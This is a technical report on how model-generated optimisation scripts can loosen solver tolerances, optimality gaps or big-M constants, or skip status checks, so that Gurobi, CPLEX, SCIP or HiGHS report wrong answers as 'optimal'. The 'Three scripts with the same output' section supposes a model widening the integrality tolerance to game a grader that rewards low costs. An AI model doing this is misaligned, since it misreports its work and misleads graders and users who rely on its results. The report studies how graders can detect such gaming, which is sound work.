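# Loosened solver tolerances and unchecked "optimal" statuses in model-written optimisation code

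## What a solver means by "optimal"

An optimisation solver is a program that searches for the decisions that minimise a quantity such as cost while satisfying a list of constraints. Companies use solvers in logistics, finance and engineering. Commercial solvers include Gurobi and CPLEX, and open-source ones include SCIP and HiGHS. Stating a business problem in the form a solver accepts has long been specialist work, but language models can now do a good part of it. Given a description in ordinary English, a model writes a short program, or "generated script", that builds the optimisation problem, calls the solver and reports a result.

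Besides defining the problem, a model-written optimisation script can loosen the tolerances the solver uses to test its answer, and it can print "optimal" when nobody has checked the result. Either way, a weak or wrong answer can be labelled optimal. How this happens depends on what a solver's "optimal" status means, which is less than the everyday word suggests.

### The depot problem

Most of the problems in this report are mixed-integer programs (MIPs). A MIP is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. In symbols, the problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, with xᵢ a whole number for every i in a chosen set. The whole-number variables usually represent indivisible items or yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build a warehouse.

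A very small MIP is enough to show nearly everything that can go wrong:

minimise 1000y
subject to x ≥ 9, x ≤ 100y, y equal to 0 or 1

Here x is the quantity of goods that passes through a depot, and y is 1 if the depot is open and 0 if it is closed. At least 9 units must pass through. An open depot handles up to 100 units and a closed one handles none, so x ≤ 100y. Opening the depot costs 1000. If y is 0, the second constraint means x can be at most 0, which violates the first. The correct answer is therefore y = 1, at a cost of 1000.

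### Branch and bound

Solvers reach such answers by branch and bound, which Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP): A Primer on the Basics* explains step by step. The solver first relaxes the problem by dropping only the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that is far easier to solve. For the depot, the relaxation gives x = 9 and y = 0.09, at a cost of 90. Because y must be a whole number, the solver branches on it, creating one smaller problem with y = 0 and another with y = 1. The first has no solution, but the second has one at a cost of 1000. Since y is whole there, it is also a solution to the original problem. It becomes the incumbent, the best solution the solver has found so far.

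A relaxation allows everything the original problem allows and more, so its lowest cost can't be higher than the true one. The relaxed cost of 90 therefore establishes, before any branching, that no solution costs less than 90. This value is called the bound. As the search continues, the bound is the lowest relaxation cost among the parts of the search that remain open, and it rises as the solver processes them. The true optimum always lies between the bound and the incumbent, as Gurobi's *MIP Logging* notes. The difference between them, absolute or relative, is the optimality gap, and the solver stops once the gap falls below a set value. In the depot problem, the bound rises from 90 to 1000, which equals the incumbent's cost, so the gap is zero.

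The depot problem is too small to need pruning, the step that makes the method practical. *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reprints a larger problem of the same shape from IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial optimisation tasks in plain language. A factory must make 2,000 units on any of four machines, each with a set-up fee, a unit cost and a capacity. Machine C costs 800 yuan to set up and 16 per unit, for up to 1,200 units. Machine A costs 1,000 and 20, for up to 900; B costs 920 and 24, for up to 1,000; and D costs more per unit than B. The relaxation fills C, makes the other 800 units on A and pays only eight ninths of A's set-up fee, for a total of about 36,889 yuan. The solver then branches on whether the factory uses A. If it does, the cost is 37,000 and every set-up variable is whole, so this solution becomes the incumbent. Without A, even the relaxation costs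 39,936, so no solution in that branch can beat 37,000 and the solver discards the branch without exploring it further.

### Why there are tolerances

All of these comparisons are exact on paper but not in a computer. Nearly all solvers calculate in double precision, a standard number format that keeps about 15 digits and that processors handle in dedicated hardware. Gurobi's *Real Numbers are not Real* shows with one-line examples that, in Python, 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ equals 1 and the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the program adds first. Even 0.1 has no exact representation. More precise formats are often ten or a hundred times slower, so solver developers accept the rounding.

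Rounding errors also accumulate over a long calculation. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* warns that a solver that required exact equality might reject the truly optimal solution because of an error in the last digit. The solver's tests therefore need some slack, which two settings provide. The feasibility tolerance is how far a constraint can be violated and still count as satisfied. The integrality tolerance is how far a value can be from a whole number and still count as whole. Gleixner (2024), in *Numerics in LP and MIP solvers*, puts typical values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹.

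The third setting, the size of optimality gap at which the solver may stop, has a different origin. It has less to do with rounding than with time, since on a hard problem closing the last fraction of a per cent can take longer than everything before it. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, give the defaults of commercial solvers as relative gaps between 0.01% and 0.0001%. (Some solvers also have a parameter with "optimality" in its name that governs the linear programs inside the search. That is a separate setting from the gap.)

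Together, these settings determine what "optimal" means. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, which lists the codes the solver returns to indicate why it stopped, defines "optimal" as solved to optimality "(subject to tolerances)". These tolerances are whatever values were in force when the solver ran, so the same "optimal" code can be returned under tight or very loose settings.

A small tolerance usually produces a small error in the answer, but does not guarantee it. JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for a modelling package in the Julia programming language, works through a linear program with 8,192 variables on a solver named SCS. With default settings, SCS reports success and a minimum of about 0.00003, but the correct value is 0.8479. No constraint is off by more than about 0.00005, which is within the default tolerance of 0.0001, but 8,086 variables are slightly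 below zero when they should not be, and these small violations add up. With the tolerance tightened to 0.000001, SCS finds 0.8478. Gleixner describes the solver's result as an exact solution to a slightly perturbed problem. Whether the perturbed problem has nearly the same answer as the original varies from one problem to another.

Hoen and Gleixner ran SCIP on MIPs, configured as a plain branch-and-bound solver, and then checked in exact arithmetic every decision it had made to accept a solution or close off a branch. On 57 easy instances, all the decisions held up in 55. Of the other two, one still ended with the right answer and one was wrong only around the eighth decimal place. On 50 instances that earlier researchers had picked for being numerically difficult, all the decisions held up in just 25. A few of the failures were enormous. For one instance, SCIP returned an objective value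 of 83 when the exact optimum is at least 1,243,230. These results suggest that "optimal" at default settings deserves a good deal of trust on well-behaved problems and rather little on badly scaled ones. They don't show how far to trust it when someone has deliberately changed the settings.

### From task text to score

In a benchmark or a training run, the solver is one step in a longer process. *SemOPT* (2026) describes the first part as three linked objects: the natural-language description, the mathematical model, and the solver code that implements it. The language model writes the last two. A separate environment runs the code, and the solver returns a status, values for the variables, an objective value and a bound. The code prints some of these results, and the grader, a program or a person, scores the printed output.

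The output often contains little information. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026), for example, the submitted answer is either one objective value or the word "infeasible" or "unbounded". For the depot problem, the answer would be 1000. It would not include the values of x and y, the bound or the tolerances.

This report concerns two steps in this chain. The first comes just before the solver call, where the script chooses the settings. A single line there can widen any of the three tolerances without changing the variables, objective or constraints of the mathematical model. A reviewer could check every term of the depot formulation, find no errors, and miss that the solver ran with an integrality tolerance of 0.1. The second step comes just after the call, where the script reports the outcome. A careful script tests the solver's status and prints a result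 only if the test succeeds, but a script can also skip the test and print "Optimal cost:" followed by whatever value is available.

Chen and colleagues print three sample scripts for the four-machine problem, from three versions of their trained model. None changes a tolerance, and all three check for the optimal status before printing a cost, though one crashes before it gets that far. Three scripts can illustrate ordinary practice but are too few to estimate a rate. As is usual even in careful scripts, each relies entirely on the status and never checks the returned values against the constraints.

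Graders differ in how much of the reporting they leave to the script. The training code behind *PEARL* (2026) appends its own probe to the generated script to capture the objective value, so the script's print statements matter less, but it does not separately require the solver to have finished with an optimal status. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) requires an optimal value, within the grader's own tolerance, before it credits a numerical answer. In both designs, the grader checks the result after the solver has run under settings the script was free to choose.

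### Three scripts with the same output

Suppose that three generated scripts for the depot problem each print "optimal, cost 90".

The first script raises the integrality tolerance to 0.1 to pass the grader. The model that wrote it has either inferred or learned in training that this grader accepts any "optimal" status and rewards lower costs. The relaxed value y = 0.09 now counts as an integer because it is within 0.1 of zero. The solver can therefore accept the relaxed solution as the incumbent, close the gap and stop.

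The second script contains the same line for a more ordinary reason. Perhaps the model copied a block of speed settings from other people's code, or perhaps it added the line to shorten a run that was likely to be slow. That motive would be understandable, since a smaller integrality tolerance can greatly increase solve times, according to JuMP's documentation. In the documentation's SCS example, the run with the tighter tolerance took 400 iterations, compared with 75 for the default.

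The third script changes no settings, but it mistakenly declares y as an ordinary continuous variable. The solver therefore gets the relaxation, solves it correctly and returns "optimal", which is true of that problem. The script passes the status on without checking that y is 0 or 1.

A grader that compares the answers with the reference optimum, 1000, rejects all three, while one that checks only the status accepts them. On harder problems, even comparing with the reference may not reveal a loosened tolerance. A script can set a wide gap, stop early on an incumbent that happens to be the best solution, and match the reference exactly, even though the solver hasn't proved that solution optimal.

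Loosening a setting can also be the right choice. If a dispatcher needs tomorrow's routes within ten minutes and does not mind paying one per cent too much, a script that sets a wide gap meets the request. Hoen and Gleixner observe that most industrial users can accept solutions that are slightly suboptimal or slightly infeasible. The depot at cost 90 is not acceptable in this way, because the task says that y is 0 or 1. Whether a setting is acceptable depends on what the task allows, so the same line of code can be suitable for one task but not another.

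The output doesn't show why a model loosened a setting. The three scripts print the same characters, so a grader that checks only those characters can't distinguish them. Reading the code distinguishes the third script, which has no tolerance line and uses the wrong variable type. The first two may be identical to the last character, so any evidence about motive has to come from outside them. The model might mention the grader in its written reasoning, which would help if that reasoning is available and faithful. An experimenter could also give the same model the same tasks many times under a grader that gives no credit for the looser setting, and count whether the tolerance line appears less often. That would show whether the grader affects the habit, but not the motive behind any single script.

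## What looser feasibility and integrality settings let through

The first depot script needed an integrality tolerance of 0.1 to reach its answer of 90. Not every solver accepts that value, because each limits its parameters to a permitted range. The four solvers have nearly the same defaults but very different maximums.

### The settings in four solvers

| Solver | What the setting governs in a MIP | Parameter | Default | Permitted range |
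|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | Constraints | FeasibilityTol | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 |
| Gurobi | Whole numbers | IntFeasTol | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 |
| CPLEX | Constraints | simplex.tolerances.feasibility | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 |
| CPLEX | Whole numbers | mip.tolerances.integrality | 10⁻⁵ | 0 to 0.5 |
| SCIP | Both | numerics/feastol | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.001 |
| HiGHS | Both | mip_feasibility_tolerance | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ upwards, no maximum |
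| HiGHS | Neither (linear programs only) | primal_feasibility_tolerance | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ upwards, no maximum |

Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* gives the Gurobi values, and Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* shows that version 13.0 still has both parameters. AIMMS, a modelling system that calls other companies' solvers, documents the same defaults and limits in *GUROBI General Feasibility* and *GUROBI MIP Integrality*. For CPLEX, which IBM owns, IBM's *feasibility tolerance* gives the constraint values and AIMMS's *CPLEX MIP Integrality* gives the integrality values. Older CPLEX scripts call the feasibility and integrality parameters EpRHS and EpInt.

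Gurobi's maximum integrality tolerance of 0.1 is just high enough to accept y = 0.09. CPLEX's maximum is 0.5, which removes the whole-number requirement because no number is more than 0.5 away from a whole number. HiGHS's *List of options* gives no maximum, so the requirement can disappear in HiGHS too.

SCIP is the strictest of the four. The parameter list for SCIP 9.0.0 has no separate integrality tolerance among its numerical settings, so numerics/feastol covers both feasibility and integrality. Its maximum is 0.001, so no permitted value would make 0.09 count as whole. A second parameter, numerics/checkfeastolfac, multiplies the tolerance when SCIP checks its best solution, and it has practically no upper limit.

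HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality* explains that the MIP solver applies mip_feasibility_tolerance to both integrality and constraints, and ignores primal_feasibility_tolerance. A script that sets primal_feasibility_tolerance to 0.1 on a MIP looks alarming to a quick reader but doesn't loosen the search. (There may be a small exception, because a user, lkapelevich, noticed in *use of tolerances* that HiGHS applied this parameter when it checked a starting solution supplied by the script.) Setting mip_feasibility_tolerance to 0.1 loosens both the integrality and the constraint checks. In the depot problem, x = 8.9 and y = 0.088 would then pass every test, at a cost of 88.

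Two other HiGHS options can cause errors just as serious, although neither has "feasibility" or "integrality" in its name. If a script sets the solver option to "simplex", "ipm" or "pdlp", HiGHS ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the relaxation of the depot problem, even though the line looks like a mere choice of algorithm. The other option, small_matrix_value, is the size at or below which HiGHS treats a coefficient as zero. Its default is 10⁻⁹, and it again has no maximum. By that definition, a value of 1 would delete x from the constraint x − 100y ≤ 0, and the depot could stay closed at a cost of 0.

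### How solvers measure a violation

A feasibility tolerance of 0.01 can mean different things, depending on how the solver measures the violation. Gleixner gives three formulas. For a constraint aᵀx ≤ b and a tolerance ε, they are:

- absolute: aᵀx − b ≤ ε
- relative: (aᵀx − b) / |b| ≤ ε
- mixed: (aᵀx − b) / max{|b|, 1} ≤ ε

SCIP uses the mixed formula, while HiGHS uses the absolute one for MIPs. Gurobi requires all constraints to hold "to a tolerance of FeasibilityTol". Its manual gives no formula, but this wording suggests an absolute tolerance.

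IBM defines the CPLEX feasibility tolerance as the amount by which a variable can violate its bounds. IBM's *Simplex Feasibility Tolerance* explains that this covers constraints too, because CPLEX turns each constraint into an equation by adding a slack variable, which measures the unused room. The constraint x ≤ 100 becomes x + s = 100 with s ≥ 0. If x is 100.01, then s is −0.01, so a limit on how far s can fall below zero also limits how far x can exceed 100. The CPLEX tolerance is also an absolute amount.

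Absolute amounts depend on units. Suppose a warehouse holds at most 100 pallets. One script counts pallets and writes x ≤ 100. Another works in thousands of pallets and writes x/1000 ≤ 0.1. The two constraints mean the same thing, but with a tolerance of 0.01 they allow very different numbers of pallets:

| Formula | Most pallets allowed by x ≤ 100 | Most pallets allowed by x/1000 ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
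| Absolute | 100.01 | 110 |
| Relative | 101 | 101 |
| Mixed | 101 | 110 |

The relative formula gives the same answer in both units, but it breaks down when b is zero or close to it, as Gleixner notes. That is a common case. The depot's constraint x ≤ 100y becomes x − 100y ≤ 0 once both variables are on the left, so the relative formula would divide by zero. The mixed formula avoids this by never dividing by less than 1, which makes it the same as the absolute formula for small values of b. (SCIP wouldn't accept a tolerance of 0.01 in any case. At its maximum of 0.001, the mixed row would read 100.1 and 101.)

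A script can therefore loosen a constraint without changing any parameter. If it writes a 100-pallet warehouse limit as x/10,000,000 ≤ 0.00001, the usual default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows 110 pallets. A solver may rescale the problem internally, which could change what it accepts. Still, a reviewer who looks only for tolerance settings would miss the loosened constraint. Gleixner advises modellers to choose units so that the largest coefficient in any row or column is at most a million times the smallest, and to make sure that the tolerances make sense for the data.

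Some linear-programming methods also allow a larger total error when the numbers in the problem are larger. PDLP, one of the methods in HiGHS, stops only when ‖Ax − b‖ ≤ (1 + ‖b‖)ε, where ‖b‖ is the overall size of the right-hand sides, and when similar conditions on the costs hold. A single limit of 1,000,000 raises the permitted error from about 10⁻⁷ to about 0.1, even if that limit has no influence on the solution. HiGHS warns that this can produce a misleading claim of optimality, so it recalculates the error using only the constraints that determine the solution and may downgrade the status from "optimal" to "unknown".

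### The depot at an integrality tolerance of 0.1

With the integrality tolerance at 0.1, the solver accepts the depot problem's relaxed value y = 0.09 as an integer because it is within 0.1 of zero. Branch and bound therefore ends without branching, and the solver returns "optimal" at a cost of 90.

The solution can't be used as a plan. If a dispatcher rounds y to 0 and closes the depot, the 9 units have nowhere to go, and opening it costs 1000, not 90. Rounding y and rechecking the constraints would expose the problem.

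The loose tolerance permits a cost of 90, but on a problem this small an actual solver might still return 1000, because solvers run a simplification step called presolve before searching. From x ≥ 9 and x ≤ 100y, presolve can work out that y is at least 0.09 and, since y must be whole, that y is 1. Whether it does so under a loose tolerance depends on how the solver rounds. If the solver applies the same slack of 0.1, it rounds 0.09 to 0 and presolve doesn't set y to 1.

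Presolve is less able to fix variables in larger problems. Suppose two depots each have a capacity of 100, and the 9 units can go through either. Either depot can stay closed if the other opens, so presolve can't use the same argument to fix either variable. The relaxation can still send all 9 units through one depot that is 9% open.

The four-machine problem from IndustryOR shows a milder version of the same error. Its relaxation sets machine A's set-up variable to 8/9, about 0.111 away from 1, so only eight ninths of the set-up fee is counted. Gurobi's maximum tolerance of 0.1 is slightly too low to accept that value, but CPLEX at 0.12 could accept it and report a cost of 36,889 yuan instead of 37,000, which is 0.3% too low. The production quantities would still be right, and the factory could reach the true optimum by rounding A's variable up to 1 and paying the whole fee. In the depot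 problem, the variable rounds down, which makes the plan impossible.

### Large constants

The number 100 in x ≤ 100y is the depot's capacity. Its other job is to force x to zero when y is zero, and any sufficiently large number would do that equally well. Modellers call such a number a "big-M". Someone who doesn't know the capacity may simply write 1,000,000. On paper, the best answer is still y = 1, at a cost of 1000. With tolerances, the choice of constant matters a great deal:

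| Constant | Relaxed value of y | Cost if the solver accepts it | Where an integrality tolerance accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1000 (correct) | Everywhere |
| 100 | 0.09 | 90 | Gurobi, CPLEX and HiGHS, if loosened above 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | 0.009 | Gurobi and CPLEX at their defaults |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000009 | 0.0009 | All four solvers at their defaults |

With a constant of 1,000,000, the default settings of Gurobi and CPLEX allow a larger error than the loosened tolerance did in the original problem. A script that does not change the tolerances can therefore still report a depot that costs less than a penny. A constant of 9 removes the error. No more than 9 units ever need to pass through the depot, so x ≤ 9y is a valid constraint, and its relaxation already gives y = 1.

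Solver makers have long known about this. *Slightly Infeasible Integer Variables* (2003), from a manual by ILOG, which then owned CPLEX, warns that coefficients over a million can magnify a tiny integrality error elsewhere in the problem. It recommends tightening both tolerances to around 10⁻⁹ and, if that isn't enough, setting the integrality tolerance to zero. Rounding may make zero unattainable, but the manual reports that the setting works on many problems.

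Gurobi calls the same effect "trickle flow": a quantity that should be zero is positive because its yes-or-no variable is very slightly above zero. Gurobi is less confident about tightening the tolerance, which it says often slows the solver and often has limited success. It recommends setting a separate parameter, IntegralityFocus, to 1 instead, so that the solver tries to find solutions that remain nearly feasible after every whole-number variable is rounded. The depot at y = 0.000009 fails that test, because y rounds to 0 and x can't be 9 when y is 0. Gurobi says the setting slows the solver modestly and doesn't always succeed.

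Tightening the integrality tolerance doesn't help if the error is in the constraint. Gleixner demonstrates this with a problem similar to the depot example, in which x must be at least 1 and the constant is a million. If the modeller divides the linking constraint by a million, it becomes 0.000001x ≤ y. Setting x = 1 and y = 0 then violates the constraint by only 10⁻⁶, which an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows. Because y is exactly 0, it passes any integrality test. Gleixner recommends avoiding large constants and, if no reasonable value is available, using an indicator constraint, which states directly that x must be 0 if y is 0.

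### Whether loosening always lowers the cost

A looser tolerance doesn't always produce a better-looking objective. It makes more points acceptable, and the best objective value in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. But the solver doesn't search for the best acceptable point, because the tolerance only permits violations and doesn't make the solver look for them. IBM states explicitly that CPLEX does not use its feasibility tolerance to relax the bounds or right-hand sides.

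If demand in the depot problem rises from 9 units to 11, the relaxation gives y = 0.11, which is too far from 0 to pass as whole at a tolerance of 0.1, so the solver branches. The y = 0 branch has no solution, so the solver reports y = 1 at a cost of 1000. At this tolerance y = 0.91 would also have passed as whole, at a cost of only 910. The solver never reaches it because the second branch requires y to be at least 1, so loosening the tolerance does not change the reported answer.

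A model trained on a grader that rewards low costs would therefore gain from loosening the tolerance only on tasks where the relaxed solution is close to whole numbers but not whole. If the relaxed solution is already whole, as with a constant of 9, the looser tolerance changes nothing.

In plain branch and bound, with a zero gap and exact arithmetic, a looser integrality tolerance can't raise the reported cost above the true optimum. Any nearly integer solution the solver accepts is the cheapest relaxed solution in its branch, so no integer solution in that branch can be cheaper. Actual runs don't have this guarantee, because changing a tolerance can change the search order, and with a nonzero gap the solver may stop on a different incumbent, which could be slightly worse. A loosened setting can therefore lower the reported cost, leave it unchanged or occasionally raise it.

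The effect of a looser tolerance also depends on the algorithm. The simplex method, which HiGHS uses for the linear programs inside a MIP, calculates each candidate solution from the constraints as written and only then applies the tolerance, so loosening the feasibility tolerance may not change the answer to a well-behaved problem. Methods such as PDLP and SCS approach a solution gradually and stop once the remaining errors are small enough, so a looser tolerance makes them stop earlier, usually with larger errors. The run in JuMP's tutorial that returned a badly wrong minimum used SCS.

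### Infeasible problems with an "optimal" answer

A loose tolerance can also let a solver return a solution to a problem that has none. Suppose the 9 units must leave the depot on a lorry that can carry only 8.995, so that x ≥ 9 and x ≤ 8.995. No value of x satisfies both, so at the default tolerance the solver should report that the problem is infeasible. With Gurobi's FeasibilityTol at its maximum of 0.01, the tolerance allows x = 9, which exceeds the lorry's limit by 0.005, and the solver can return "optimal" at a cost of 1000. SCIP could also accept x = 9 at its much lower maximum tolerance, because the mixed formula divides the excess by 8.995 and gets about 0.0006.

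Loosening the integrality tolerance can also make an infeasible problem appear feasible. The equation 2y = 1 has no whole-number solution, but CPLEX with an integrality tolerance of 0.5 can accept y = 0.5. When a benchmark problem's correct answer is "infeasible", as it can be in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, code with a loosened tolerance can report a plausible number instead.

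Tolerances can also be too tight. IBM warns that CPLEX may wrongly report that a problem is infeasible if the feasibility tolerance is too low, and AIMMS gives the same warning about the integrality tolerance. A grader that forced every script to use the tightest permitted values would therefore reject some correct models.

### When the manuals recommend a change

The manuals give little support for loosening integrality to gain speed. According to Gurobi, very tight values of IntFeasTol can increase the running time significantly, but loosening it "rarely reduces runtime". ILOG's older manual says the default isn't zero because branching on a variable that is off by less than 10⁻⁵ is usually a waste of computing time. That justifies a small tolerance, but not one of 0.1. A script that raises IntFeasTol to 0.1 with a comment about speed goes against Gurobi's advice, although its author, human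 or model, may not know that.

The case for adjusting the feasibility tolerance is stronger. Gurobi says that tightening it can greatly increase the number of iterations on numerically difficult problems. IBM suggests raising it when the solver has trouble maintaining feasibility, and says that a small adjustment may improve performance if the solver reports infeasibility late in a run. IBM also suggests lowering the tolerance after a solve if there is any doubt that the solution is optimal.

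AIMMS gives the opposite advice for Gurobi in an almost identical sentence, recommending a lower value when the solver has trouble maintaining feasibility. This is probably a mistake, since the same entry warns that too low a value can make Gurobi report a feasible problem as infeasible. But a person or language model that learned from both sets of documentation could find a published reason to raise or lower the setting.

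## Optimality-gap settings, stopping limits and the status that results

Solver manuals recommend a wider optimality gap much more readily than a looser integrality tolerance. ILOG told CPLEX users that many problems don't need an answer within the default 0.01% of the optimum, and that insisting on one in those cases wastes computing time. A wider gap doesn't loosen the constraints, so the resulting plan still works, although it may be worse than the best one. But some solvers give this plan the same status as one they have proved to be the best.

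### How each solver calculates the gap

The formulas differ slightly. If P is the incumbent's cost and D is the bound, the relative gap is:

- Gurobi and HiGHS: |P − D| / |P|
- CPLEX: |P − D| / (|P| + 10⁻¹⁰)
- SCIP: |P − D| / |D|

The small constant in the CPLEX formula prevents division by zero. Energy Exemplar documents the same formula for the gap setting in PLEXOS, its energy-planning program. The SCIP formula comes from an older parameter list reproduced in a Stack Overflow answer, *scip setting absolute tolerance*. Recent versions of SCIP divide by whichever of P and D is closer to zero, which is still D when the solver is minimising a positive cost.

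Each solver also has an absolute gap, which is simply |P − D| in the units of the objective.

| Solver | Relative gap | Default | Absolute gap | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | MIPGap | 0.0001 | MIPGapAbs | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CPLEX | mip.tolerances.mipgap | 0.0001 | mip.tolerances.absmipgap | 10⁻⁶ |
| SCIP | limits/gap | 0 | limits/absgap | 0 |
| HiGHS | mip_rel_gap | 0.0001 | mip_abs_gap | 10⁻⁶ |

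The Gurobi and HiGHS rows follow their current manuals. For CPLEX, the relative default comes from ILOG and the absolute default from IBM's *absolute MIP gap tolerance*, which covers version 12.9. IBM's *List of CPLEX parameters* still includes both settings for version 22.1.2. Older CPLEX scripts call them EpGap and EpAGap.

A default of 0.0001 means 0.01%, which is less than 4 yuan on the four-machine problem, whose optimum is 37,000 yuan. SCIP's default is zero, so it continues until the bound meets the incumbent.

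The solver stops as soon as either the relative or the absolute gap is within its tolerance, so a script can leave the relative tolerance at its default and still stop early by loosening the absolute one. The default can also depend on how the script calls the solver. For example, the modelling system GAMS replaces HiGHS's relative gap tolerance with its own setting, optcr.

### A search that stops at 105

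Suppose a minimisation problem has an optimal value of 101. Partway through the search, the solver has an incumbent with a value of 105 and a lower bound of 100. Gurobi, HiGHS and CPLEX all calculate the gap as 5/105, or about 4.8%. If the script sets the relative gap tolerance to 5%, the solver stops and the script reports 105.

SCIP calculates the gap as 5/100, or exactly 5%. According to its parameter list, SCIP stops only when the gap is below the setting, so it would continue with a setting of 5% but stop with a setting of 5.1%.

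The reported cost of 105 is 4/101, or about 4.0%, above the optimum of 101. The solver can't calculate that figure because it hasn't found the solution that costs 101. It has only established that the optimal cost is between 100 and 105.

The next table compares the status each solver returns at this point with the one it returns after closing the gap completely. (For SCIP, it assumes a setting of 5.1%.)

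| Solver | Gap setting stops the search at 105 | Bound meets the incumbent at 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | OPTIMAL | OPTIMAL |
| HiGHS | kOptimal | kOptimal |
| CPLEX | CPXMIP_OPTIMAL_TOL (102) | CPXMIP_OPTIMAL (101) |
| SCIP | SCIP_STATUS_GAPLIMIT (25) | SCIP_STATUS_OPTIMAL |

Gurobi groups MIPGap and MIPGapAbs with the tolerances and states that a search that meets either one ends "with an optimal result". It puts time limits and similar settings in a separate group and says that reaching one of those produces "a non-optimal termination status". Gurobi also has a SUBOPTIMAL status, but only for runs in which the solver was unable to satisfy its optimality tolerances. At 105 the solver has satisfied those tolerances because the script loosened them.

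HiGHS is similar. Its documentation describes the two gap settings as determining "whether optimality has been reached", and *Enums*, which lists every status the solver can return, includes none for stopping at a gap.

IBM's *Solution Status Codes by Number in the CPLEX Callable Library (C API)* lists codes 101 and 102 separately, and CPLEX's *CPXMIP_OPTIMAL_TOL* defines 102 as an optimal solution within the tolerance set by EpGap or EpAGap. In output that adriana_v (2012) posted on an IBM forum, in *cplexmilp in matlab*, the accompanying text is "integer optimal, tolerance".

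Code 102 is weak evidence of a loosened setting because a run at the default gap can also return it. In *problem "optimal integer solution within mipgap or absmipgap" between CPLEX and Gurobi* (2017), a user asked how to remove the extra words from the CPLEX message, since Gurobi reported a plain "optimal solution" with almost the same objective. Robert Fourer replied that both solvers have a default relative gap of 0.0001. The user had mistaken a difference in wording for a difference in quality. A grader that rejected every 102 would repeat that mistake and reject many ordinary CPLEX runs.

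SCIP's status is the clearest of the four. It means that the solver was interrupted because it reached the gap limit. The default limit is zero, so this status normally means that the script or something around it changed the setting. The status's code number is less dependable than its name. The number was 7 in SCIP 3.1 and is 25 now, so a script that compares the status with a remembered number may misread it.

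Gurobi's log includes the tolerance, which its status code omits. A user's output in *Tolerances and warm-starts* ends with "Optimal solution found (tolerance 1.00e-04)". In the example, the tolerance in that line would be 5.00e-02. But many scripts turn the log off to keep their output tidy, which leaves only the word OPTIMAL.

### What a loose gap still guarantees

However wide the gap, the true optimum still lies between the bound and the incumbent, which limits how bad the reported answer can be. Write z* for the true optimum and ε for the relative gap setting, and assume that costs are positive. With the Gurobi formula, the solver stops when P − D ≤ εP, which rearranges to P ≤ D/(1 − ε). Since D is never more than z*, it follows that

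P ≤ z*/(1 − ε)

A setting of 5% allows an answer up to 5.3% above the optimum, because the gap is a fraction of the incumbent, which is larger than the bound. At 50%, the answer can be twice the optimum. At 100% there is no limit, since any incumbent meets the setting once the bound is above zero. SCIP's formula gives P ≤ (1 + ε)z* instead, so its answer can be at most 5% above the optimum at a setting of 5%, and at most double the optimum at 100%.

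The script no longer has proof that nothing better exists. In the example, the solver hasn't ruled out a solution with a cost of 104, 101 or even 100. The gap measures only cost, so it also doesn't show whether the decisions in the solver's answer resemble the best ones.

In the four-machine problem, the factory could fill machine C and make the other 800 units on B, for 40,120 yuan. If a solver found that plan first, the relaxation would already give a bound of 36,889, so the gap would be 8.1%. With MIPGap at 10%, Gurobi could stop there and return OPTIMAL. The factory would then set up B instead of A and pay 3,120 yuan too much. Setting MIPGapAbs to 4,000 would have the same effect. On such a small problem, a solver would probably find the better plan almost immediately, but on a large one the first few incumbents are often poor.

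A solver given a loose gap setting can still return a solution with a small gap. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that the setting is an upper limit on the final gap, which may be much smaller because the gap falls in jumps. In *MIP Relative Optimality Tolerance*, Zaulir (2019) reports trying CPLEX settings of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% to see how much time each would save, but the solver always finished with a gap of 0.12% or less. Marcel Hunting replied that, according to the solver's output, CPLEX had found only one incumbent, which was already within 0.01% of the bound, so it could never have stopped with a 10% gap. Determining the gap a script actually reached therefore requires the final incumbent and bound, not just the setting.

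The guarantee also holds only if the incumbent is a valid solution. The depot answer of 90 had a gap of zero, but the true optimum was 1000. A small gap therefore doesn't rule out an error caused by a loosened integrality or feasibility tolerance.

### When the percentage misleads

A relative gap depends on the size of the objective, which can include costs that no decision affects. Suppose the script in the 105 example adds a fixed rent of 50,000 to the objective. The incumbent becomes 50,105 and the bound 50,100. The difference is still 5, but the relative gap falls from 4.8% to just under 0.01%, so by their formulas Gurobi, CPLEX and HiGHS can all stop at their default settings.

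The rent may be a real cost, and it belongs in the answer if the task asks for total cost. But the part of the cost that the decisions control is 4% too high, even though the script has not loosened any tolerance. CPLEX issues a warning, *CPXMI_EPGAP_OBJOFFSET*, when a solution meets the relative tolerance but would not if the constant were removed from the objective. IBM recommends removing the constant or decreasing the tolerance.

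A relative gap can be too strict when the objective is near zero. If a script minimises unmet demand and the solver finds a plan with none, the incumbent is 0. Gurobi defines the relative gap as infinite when the incumbent is 0 and the bound isn't, so even a very large MIPGap won't stop the search. ILOG recommends using the absolute gap when objective values are close to zero.

The relative gap can also rise as the solution improves. Suppose the objective is to minimise cost minus revenue, and the solver has an incumbent of 20 and a bound of −10. The gap is 30/20, or 150%. If the solver finds a better solution at 5, the gap becomes 15/5, or 300%. With MIPGap set to 2, the solver would stop at the first solution, but it would keep searching if it had found the second one first.

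Absolute gaps avoid these problems but depend on units, as absolute feasibility tolerances do. HiGHS's default of 10⁻⁶ is negligible if the objective is in yuan, but it amounts to 1,000 yuan if the objective is in billions of yuan.

### Time, node and solution limits

Other settings end the search without a claim of optimality. The most common is a time limit. A node limit caps the number of smaller problems the solver examines during branch and bound, and a solution limit stops the solver after it finds a given number of valid solutions.

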